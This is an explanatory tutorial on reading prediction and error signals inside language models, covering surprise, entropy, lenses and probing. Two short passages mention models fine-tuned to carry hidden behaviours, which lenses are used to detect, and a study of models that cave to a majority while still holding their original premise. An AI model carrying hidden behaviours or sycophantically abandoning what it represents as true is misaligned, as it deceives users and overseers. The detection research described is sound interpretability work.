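# Interpreting prediction and error signals inside language models

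## What counts as a prediction and an error inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. To produce a chat assistant's reply, software picks one item according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) motivate this work by pointing to the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

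One part of this work studies failed predictions, where a model gives a word a low probability, the word appears anyway, and the model continues from it. Researchers want to know whether anything inside the network tracks that mismatch, and whether the model's later output depends on it. The literature is harder to read than it should be because papers use "error" to mean quite different things.

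### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a single stack that predicts each token from those before it. A token is a word or a piece of one, but tokens can match words badly. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, whose tokenizer cuts "don't" into "don" and "'t".

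For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding, and from then on it keeps one running vector per position. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, layer $\ell$ does the following:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. If we unroll the equation, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Because the vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to a prediction.

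Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies into the current position's stream. A mask sets the match score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

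The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$ into a much longer one, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ projects the result back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. Single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans, so a neuron that fires at surprising tokens may well fire for other reasons too.

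Most models also normalise the stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size before a component uses it. For a fixed input, this mostly reweights the contributions, so Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations.

At the bottom of the stack the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts it. At the top it holds something from which the model can read off the next token. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last vector into one raw score per vocabulary token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole read-out as

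$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN is the normalisation step and $L$ the last layer. This distribution is what "prediction" means in the strict sense. Anything that researchers read from an earlier layer is a partial prediction, and it depends on the method of reading.

### Surprise, entropy and excess surprise

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens, with the invented scores (logits) below. Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

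| Next token | Logit | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| Canberra | 0.69 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.50 |

Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that appeared next. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes.

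Entropy is the surprise to expect before the token arrives, which is the average of the three surprises weighted by their probabilities:

$$H = 0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.80$$

Excess surprise is surprise minus entropy. "Melbourne" has a surprise of 2.30 and an excess of 1.50. (The table rounds each figure separately.) Subtracting entropy matters because an improbable token is only notable when the model had concentrated its probability on a few continuations. If ten continuations each had probability 0.1, any of them would also have a surprise of 2.30, but the entropy would be 2.30 too, so the excess would be zero. When software samples directly from the model's probabilities, the excess averages zero over many draws. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also divides the excess by the entropy to make tokens from confident and unconfident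 contexts comparable. For "Melbourne", this ratio is about 1.9.

All of this is measured per token. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) follows the usual practice of summing surprise over a word's tokens, but the sum doesn't show how the surprise was distributed among them. When a word is split into two tokens, the first may account for nearly all of it. Kiegeland and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the unit on scientific grounds and say which one they chose, instead of inheriting it from the tokenizer. The advice is quite relevant inside a model, where each token of a word has its own position and activations.

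### Four things called "error"

If the sentence continues as "The capital of Australia is Sydney," it is false, because the capital is Canberra. This example shows the difference between four uses of the word "error."

Surprise at the token just read is calculated from that token and the distribution the model predicted at the previous position, not from facts about Australia. The model gave "Sydney" the highest probability, so the surprise is low and the excess surprise is negative.

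An answer error compares the model's output with the world or the task. If the model itself produced "Sydney", it made an answer error without any surprise. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes similar cases in instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), where the final layers push the top token's probability to 0.95 or more whether or not the answer is correct. A method that looks only for surprise would miss such a mistake, because the surprise at 0.95 is just 0.05 nats. Correct text can also be surprising. If a human-written text continues with "Canberra", the continuation is right, but the example model's surprise is 1.61 nats.

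An intermediate layer's disagreement with the final output can also count as an error. Researchers detect it with a lens, a method that converts an intermediate layer's vector into scores over the vocabulary. The layer that disagrees may be the one with the right answer. For a question about Australia's capital, for example, the lens might rank "Canberra" first halfway through the model and "Sydney" first later on. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studies the reverse order, in which a model leans towards the wrong answer in its middle layers and then recovers, but it uses the model's own final output as the standard rather than the truth. Its test items are 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a polarity word such as a negation. At every layer, the method takes the difference between the two candidate answers' logits for each prompt, then subtracts the second prompt's difference from the first's,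 which cancels any general preference for a common word.

A layer whose top-ranked token differs from the model's final prediction may not have made a mistake. *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-specialists that a transformer builds its prediction gradually, and later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives an example from a 12-layer model, where "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the MLP of the second-to-last layer. One could call "planet" an error in the earlier layers, or just the partial result of an unfinished computation.

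In the remaining use, the error is the deviation that experimenters cause by adding a vector to the activations, and it has nothing to do with the text. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which replaces $h$ at a chosen layer $L$ with $h + \alpha\, r_L \hat v$ for every token of a chosen sentence. Here $\hat v$ is a unit vector, $r_L$ is the usual size of the stream at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses "error correction" for the response of later layers to such a disturbance. Its experiments alter the stream at an early layer, by default layer 2, and measure how far the activations at the second-to-last layer move. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the trace of an added vector decays exponentially over the following layers. So the later layers could shrink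 a disturbance added at "Australia" while the model still gave the wrong answer, "Sydney", with much the same probability.

Papers mix these uses. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) applies the term "prediction error" to the negative log-probability of the true next token at each layer. The formula is the same as for surprise, but the probabilities come from a lens, and the result equals the surprise defined above only at the last layer.

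### Where a surprise signal could be computed

Anyone with access to the model's outputs can compute surprise exactly from the probability that the distribution at one position gave to the token that came next. This is awkward for the network itself, because the distribution and that token are never in the same place.

The stack at "is" works its way up and produces its distribution at the top. Only then does "Sydney" enter, at the bottom of the stack for the next position. A component that computes surprise has to combine the identity of the new token with the probability that the old position gave it. Attention is the obvious route for fetching the second ingredient, but an attention head at layer $\ell$ of the new position can read only what earlier positions held below layer $\ell$. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of states within reach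 of position $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

Even the last layer cannot access the previous position's final output, because the model never stores that vector in the cache that attention reads from.

During generation, the chosen token itself provides one other path. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put its capacity at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Those bits only identify the token, so "Sydney" enters with the same embedding whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.07.

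A standard transformer therefore has to reconstruct surprise, either from the partial predictions that the previous position held lower down or by redoing some of the work at the new position. How good the partial predictions are depends on depth. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, a lens with a small learned correction at each layer named the true next token 39.0% of the time at the last layer and 37.3% one layer earlier, but only 16.2% after the sixth layer. A comparison near the top could be nearly as good as the real thing. It would also come too late to be of much use at that position, with hardly any layers left to act on it, though later positions could still pick it up in their own upper layers. An early comparison leaves plenty of room for further processing and has a much cruder prediction to work with. (The percentages show what a trained read-out can extract. Whether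 attention heads extract the same thing is a separate question.)

The depth limit can also make models fail on questions that need two steps of recall. In a 2024 experiment cited by Tirosh and colleagues, models sometimes resolved the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to complete the second. Routing the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures. Two proposed architectures remove the limit. Wang and colleagues feed the previous top-layer vector back in with the next token, and Tirosh and colleagues feed back a truncated copy of the output distribution. In such a model, the first layer could compare the arriving token with the previous prediction more or less directly.

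A researcher who looks for surprise in an ordinary model's activations uses the exact value as the target, but the network could at best hold an approximation. The two should differ most for tokens whose probability changes a lot in the final layers. G. and Lindsey report an internal representation that tracks surprise and affects later entropy, but they do not establish the mechanism behind that effect.

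### Predictive coding and the training loss

Readers who know some neuroscience will think of predictive coding here. In that theory, as Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, set it out, feedback connections carry predictions from higher brain areas down to lower ones, and feedforward connections carry the prediction errors up. The brain uses the errors quickly, to revise its current estimate of the world, and slowly, to adjust the connections themselves. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) writes the error at level $l$ as

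$$\epsilon_l = x_l - g_l(x_{l+1})$$

that is, the activity at that level minus what the level above predicted for it.

A standard transformer has no layer built to predict the activity of the layer below it. Within one pass, higher layers send nothing down to lower ones, and the residual stream sums contributions with no built-in step that subtracts expected from actual values. Rao and colleagues count next-token training as a form of predictive coding, which is a fair description of the objective but not of the architecture. A trained model might still have learned to compute something that behaves like an error signal, but showing this would require evidence from its activations.

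The training loss can also be mistaken for an error signal inside the model, because it has the same formula as surprise. During training, a program runs the model over existing text, takes minus the log-probability of each true next token, adds up the results and adjusts the weights to make the total smaller. This calculation happens outside the network, after the output. It isn't done when people use the model, because the weights stay fixed and the software needs only the probabilities to pick a token. Training can still favour an internal surprise signal indirectly, if tracking surprise at one token helps the model predict later tokens.

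### Tools for finding and testing a signal

Besides lenses, five methods recur in this work.

- A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as surprise, from a language model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes.
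- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run to see how the output moves.
- Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run and measures the change in output.

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what the activations contain. A probe can detect information that no later layer uses, so showing that the model depends on a surprise signal requires one of the methods that change the run.

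## Reading the next-token prediction at each layer

Vectors at earlier layers have the same width as the last one, so a researcher can normalise any of them, apply the unembedding and get a probability for every token. The result may be nonsense, because the layers in between would have changed the vector first. Lenses differ in how they make up for those layers:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(T_\ell(h_\ell))\big)$$

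Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $T_\ell$ is a map the researcher supplies for that layer. The normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$ come from the model itself.

### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The logit lens leaves the vector unchanged, $T_\ell(h) = h$, so it needs no fitting. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it on the forum LessWrong in 2020. It assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that this assumption can fail because only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, while earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction is useful for the next computation.

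The tuned lens first applies an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector: $T_\ell(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after finding that the logit lens was biased towards certain tokens and failed entirely on some models of the time. To fit a tuned lens, researchers keep the language model fixed and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout resembles the model's final distribution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) follows this recipe. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens at the outset, and training then lowers the KL divergence:

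$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell) = \sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions match. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the true next word, so a good one also predicts the model's mistakes.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. If someone nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final vectors at that position and at later ones move slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of those rates of change, one for each pair of coordinates. The lens averages it over many texts, over the positions $t$ of the nudge, and over the positions $t'$ where the effect arrives:

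$$T_\ell(h) = J_\ell h, \qquad J_\ell = \big\langle\, \partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t} \,\big\rangle_{t' \ge t}$$

The angle brackets stand for the average, which Anthropic takes by default over a thousand excerpts of 128 tokens each. For each excerpt, a program runs the model forwards and then backpropagates from one coordinate of the final vector, summed over all positions. This backward pass gives the derivatives at every layer and position. No position can influence an earlier one, so the sum contains only effects on $t' \ge t$. The program repeats this for each coordinate of the stream, usually several thousand in total. This takes much more computation than the logit lens, but it is needed only once per model, and each later reading takes a single matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code skips the first 16 positions of each excerpt because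 their activations have unusual statistics.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. Token A has the unembedding row (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−1, −1). We leave out normalisation.

Take the intermediate vector $h = (0, 2)$. Its products with the three rows are 0 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C, so the logit lens ranks B first, with a probability of 0.87. Now suppose that the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, which they can do by adding (2, −2) to the stream. The final vector is (2, 0), and the model outputs A with a probability of 0.87. The logit lens got this wrong because it left out the swap. A lens that includes it gets A:

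$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A swap is linear, so its derivative is the same matrix at every input, and averaging the derivative doesn't change it. Training a tuned lens on varied enough data would produce the same matrix and a constant term of zero.

Real layers treat the same vector differently in different contexts. If they swapped the coordinates in half of all contexts and left them unchanged in the other half, every entry of the average Jacobian would be 0.5, and the J-lens would turn (0, 2) into (1, 1). A and B would then tie at 0.49 each, although in each context the model gives one of them 0.87. If the layers instead swapped the coordinates in half of the contexts, and swapped them and reversed their signs in the other half, the Jacobians would cancel and their average would be zero. All three tokens would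 then tie, even though the vector makes the model output A in half of the contexts and C in the other half.

This isn't only a feature of toy examples. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that the average can behave quite differently from the matrices that went into it. They also worked out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of unit length, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

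$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). The topic of a document, which changes little from one token to the next, scores high on this measure, while the type of the current word scores low. This is a drawback when looking for error signals, because a reaction to one surprising token might last only a position or two, or push the output in a different direction in each text, and the averaging would weaken it in both cases.

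### What each lens measures

The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. The tuned lens shows what the final output will probably be, given that layer's vector and what the lens learned about typical outputs during training. The J-lens shows what the vector disposes the model to output now or later, on average across contexts. Barez and colleagues' survey therefore lists the J-lens under decoding "computational dispositions".

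The J-lens's top word may have nothing to do with the next token, so the J-lens is not a next-token forecast. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few.

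Anthropic also scored the lenses as forecasters, by comparing each readout with the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as its training would lead one to expect. The J-lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. A result on an open model fits this. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, counted back from the top of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for as long as the J-lens's top token matched the true next token. The run averaged 0.94 layers. (The average includes tokens that the model itself failed to predict.)

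A "surprise" calculated from a J-lens readout wouldn't measure how badly the layer predicted the next token. It's easy to calculate one by mistake because the readout is a list of numbers that sum to one.

### Prompts with an unspoken intermediate step

Some questions require a model to work out a word that it never writes. For example, to complete a statement about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it helps to get from webs to "spider" and then to "eight". Anthropic's researchers assembled six sets of such prompts, in which the intermediate word appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. They counted the word as recovered at $k$ if it ranked among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, then combined the recovery rates for different values of $k$ into one score. A lens that always ranks the intermediate word first scores 1.

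The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on questions with several steps of recall and on word associations, and by a substantial margin on multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last on every set and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

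In one prompt, the model had to go through "Mars" to reach the answer, "red". The J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers went up. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (layers are scaled from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top). The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. Its training rewards predicting the eventual answer from early clues, which pushes the intermediate word down the list.

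The researchers also intervened on the residual stream to test whether the model computes with the words that appear in a readout. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the stream, which is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$ for the J-lens or of $W_U$ for the logit lens. On the multi-step recall prompts, removing the intermediate word's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing its logit- or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one intermediate word for another along J-lens directions also flipped the final answer more often, in three models of different sizes.

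I would give the interventions more weight than the recovery scores, because the interventions test for an effect on the answer. However, the inventors of the J-lens ran both tests, and they tested the kind of content they designed it to find. The same paper says that the logit lens is very useful in practice and captures much of the same content as the J-lens, somewhat less reliably.

### The layers in which readouts make sense

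In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are coherent from about layer 38 to about layer 92 on the same scale. Below layer 38, the scores look close to random, and the top token at one position has little connection with those at neighbouring positions. Above layer 38, a few words stand out and tend to persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, this persistence disappears and agreement with the model's next token rises sharply.

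The comparison between lenses also divides by depth:

- Up to layer 33, no two lenses agree on a top token. Directions in the tuned lens are almost the same as in the logit lens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The tuned lens still predicts the output better, but the advantage comes almost entirely from its constant $b_\ell$, a correction that is the same for every input.
- Between about 38 and 58, the J-lens starts to recover intermediate words that the logit lens mostly misses. The cosine similarity between their directions climbs from near zero to around 0.7, yet their top tokens still rarely match.
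- From about 62 to 92, the logit lens catches up and its readouts converge with those of the J-lens. The tuned lens continues to report the eventual output.
- In the final layers all the lenses give the next-token prediction.

It isn't clear why the early layers are unreadable. They may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate. Anthropic's researchers tried to locate the boundary without a lens. They fed the model blends of two country names' embeddings in ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and recorded where the resulting vector lay between the vectors for the two names alone. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it settled near one country or the other. So something in the model does change at about that depth,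 but the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier layers hold anything the model could put into words.

Yan and colleagues give a reason to think the lens itself introduces error. A single matrix can't reproduce the curvature of a nonlinear network, and in Qwen3-8B the resulting error grew with distance from the output. They also treat the average Jacobian as an approximation to the best linear fit, but the two are equal only if activations are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues count this departure as a second source of error, which was also larger in early layers.

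Other limits apply at every depth. The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can only show concepts that fit into a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Anthropic tried a variant for longer words, based on average activations just before the word appears, but describes it as a proof of concept that shares some of the tuned lens's faults. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers.

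### Comparisons on open models

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, low layers gave plausible but uninformative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The order agrees with Anthropic's findings, but the test covered only one prompt on one model.

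In a larger comparison with a different purpose, Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B to contain hidden behaviours. They extracted the directions along which training had changed the weights, then decoded these with different lenses to see how high a word naming the behaviour would rank. The J-lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined the layers into one ranking, the J-lens rarely helped, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers at once.

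A refinement called the J++-lens did better, beating the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in a set of labelled tasks. It also changes the backward pass to reduce noise. These results concern changes in weights, so they're only indirect evidence about readouts from running text, but they suggest that the plain average is rather crude.

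Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence that the J-lens averages. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of layer-and-position cells with the intermediate concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks. They describe the work as unfinished and didn't compare their lens with the logit or tuned lens.

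Choosing between a logit lens and a tuned lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity*, which studies whether open models can explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

### Plotting surprise, rank and entropy for one token

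Suppose we want to know how the prediction of a particular token developed. The vector to read is the one at the position before the token, because that position produced the prediction. If the token is $x_{t+1}$, the layerwise surprise is

$$s_\ell = -\log p_\ell(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

The entropy comes from the same distribution $p_\ell$, and the token's rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher score. We calculate all three at every layer and plot them against depth. Researchers have also compared the surprise at each layer with human reading times.

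The table shows the prediction for "Canberra" at each layer of a model with a three-token vocabulary, using the earlier prompt "The capital of Australia is". All the numbers are invented, and the last row repeats the distribution from the earlier example.

| Layer | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Surprise of "Canberra" (nats) | Rank of "Canberra" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 3.22 | 3 | 0.39 |
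| Middle | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Last | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 2 | 0.80 |

The correct answer ranks first in the middle layer, but its log-probability then falls 1.10 nats by the output. A plot of the final distribution alone wouldn't show this. The table also shows why one curve isn't enough. Entropy is lowest in the early layer, but if the lens favours "Melbourne" whatever the text, the low entropy reflects the lens and not the model's confidence. "Canberra" would still rank second at the last layer if its probability were 0.45 instead of 0.20, although its surprise would halve.

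Surprise and entropy make sense for the logit and tuned lenses. Rank is safer for the J-lens, since its probabilities don't estimate the next token. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether language models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, shows how to handle names that span several tokens. It applies the logit lens and the J-lens at the last token of the prompt, finds the rank of the first token of each content word in a name, and keeps the best rank. It excludes tokens that two candidate names share, as well as the last layer, where both lenses return the model's output.

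Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for several open models. *Silent Dissent* used these for Qwen and Llama models but refitted the one for Gemma, because the available lens was for the base model, not the instruction-tuned version under study. The refit used only 100 text sequences. In Anthropic's tests, a J-lens averaged over as few as 10 prompts recovered intermediates better than the logit and tuned lenses.

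### Choosing a lens and recognising failure

The logit lens is a sensible place to start because it needs no training and works reasonably well in the upper layers. The tuned lens is better for finding when the final answer becomes predictable, and the J-lens is suited to finding concepts that the model may be using without writing them down. It's usually worth running two of them, since a pattern that appears with only one lens may be an artifact of that lens. *Wrong Before Right* includes controls of this kind for its claim that models lean towards a wrong answer and then recover.

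The most obvious failure is gibberish in the early layers' readouts. Those layers may still encode useful information, so an early surprise of 15 nats shouldn't count as a large prediction error. A more careful plot would start at the layer where readouts on ordinary text become coherent, which researchers have to identify for each model.

Biased tokens are harder to notice, because a wrong word can look meaningful when it fits the topic. A simple check is to run the lens on a few dozen unrelated texts. If the same tokens rank high at the same layer across these texts, we can learn little from them about any particular text. For a tuned lens, we can also set $b_\ell$ to zero and see how much of the readout remains.

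A trained lens can skip to the answer by using clues that the model itself hasn't yet combined. Such a lens produces the most convincing plots, because surprise falls early and stays low, as if the model had computed the answer almost at once. If the tuned lens shows "red" at layer 38 while the J-lens shows "color", the answer was predictable from that layer's vector, but the model may not have computed it yet.

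### What else the curves contain

Even a sound readout can carry information that has little to do with the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *What do your logits know?*. They showed three open vision-language models pictures of geometric objects or everyday scenes and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They used a tuned lens to record the logits of "Yes" and "No" at every layer, then trained probes to recover facts about the picture from these logits.

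In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the two curves identified the colour of the object the question was about with 62% accuracy. Chance was 12%, and a probe on the full residual stream at its best layer reached 85%. The final "Yes" and "No" logits alone gave 14%, so most of the colour information in the curves came from earlier layers. Across the models, the probes also recovered properties not mentioned in the question and could estimate how many other objects were in the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this estimate was off by 1.13 on average, compared with 2.00 for the baseline.

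The final layer also holds much of this information, spread over more tokens. When the researchers used as many of the top final logits as there were numbers in the two curves, colour accuracy rose to 85%, and the error in the object count was 1.27. With only the top 20 logits, which many commercial interfaces reveal, probes on the same model still identified the colour 37% to 48% of the time, depending on how many tokens were tracked across queries.

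A bump in a layerwise plot of "Yes" may therefore reflect the colour of a sphere as much as a change in the model's answer. The curves also don't show what the model uses, because the researcher calculates the tuned-lens logit at layer 20 and the model never does.

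## Probing for surprise at the token just read

A lens translates activations into vocabulary tokens, so it can't directly read out surprise. A model might store the fact that the last token was improbable along some direction in its activations, but researchers can't identify that direction from the unembedding. To find such a direction, they have to fit a probe to examples whose surprise they already know.

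### Choosing a quantity and collecting activations

The natural place to look is the position of the token just read, because the model can't compare that token with its earlier prediction any sooner. Several related quantities could be present there. Suppose the three-token example model reads "The capital of Australia is" followed by "Melbourne".

| Quantity | Symbol | Value at "Melbourne" (nats) |
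|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the incoming token | $S_t$ | 2.30 |
| Entropy of the distribution that predicted it | $H_t$ | 0.80 |
| Excess surprise | $S_t - H_t$ | 1.50 |
| Entropy of the next prediction | $H_{t+1}$ | depends on what can follow "Melbourne" |

A probe for surprise can easily pick up entropy instead. Entropy is the average surprise to expect, so many high-surprise tokens come from contexts where many continuations were plausible. A probe could therefore predict surprise fairly well from entropy alone, which is fixed before the token is read. Excess surprise is a stricter target because it leaves out the surprise expected from the context.

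To collect the data, researchers run the model over a large set of texts, save the residual-stream vector of every token at the layers of interest, and calculate $S_t$ and $H_t$ from the logits of the same run. They should set aside whole documents for testing, because if neighbouring tokens from one document are in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by using features specific to that document.

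### Fitting a probe or averaging within bins

A linear probe predicts surprise as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Fitting it means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \big(w \cdot h_t + b - S_t\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. The test is how much of the variation in surprise the fitted probe explains on the held-out documents.

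G. and Lindsey instead sorted the vectors by surprise, split them into 20 or 40 bins of equal size and averaged the vectors in each bin. These averages can show a shape that a linear probe misses. Suppose the low, middle and high bins have averages (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). The first coordinate rises with surprise, so a linear probe will use it. The second separates the middle bin from the two extremes, but a linear probe misses it because it doesn't rise or fall overall.

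The averages also supply the vectors for steering. If $c_k$ is the average of bin $k$ and $\bar c$ the mean of all bins, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + f\,(c_k - \bar c)$$

where $f$ sets the strength. At $f = 1$, a vector that starts at the overall mean lands on the average of bin $k$.

However, averaging keeps every difference between the bins, including those unrelated to surprise. If the lowest bin is full of commas and "the" and the highest is full of rare nouns, the averages will differ in whatever the model stores about word frequency, and they will line up in order. An ordered curve is fairly weak evidence because any stored quantity that rises steadily with surprise would produce one.

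### Controls for the probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the surprise values among the tokens and repeat the fit. A linear probe on Llama's 70-billion-parameter models has 8,192 weights, so it can usually fit even shuffled values perfectly when there are fewer training tokens than weights. On held-out text, a probe fitted to shuffled values should explain nothing. If it explains something, information has leaked between the training and held-out text.

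Shuffling doesn't detect a probe that works by identifying the token. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) address this by giving every word type one random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label, and it can then label held-out text correctly because the same words appear there. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real-task and control-task scores selectivity. The equivalent for surprise is to give each token type a random number. We learn little about surprise from a probe that predicts these numbers about as well as it predicts surprise.

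The remaining controls deal with quantities that vary together with surprise:

- Rare tokens are more surprising on average, so a probe may be reading the token's frequency.
- Tokens near the start of a text have little context to predict them, so a probe may be reading position.
- The next prediction is often less certain after a surprising token. In the upper layers, where the stream is turning into that prediction, a probe may be reading the model's output probabilities.

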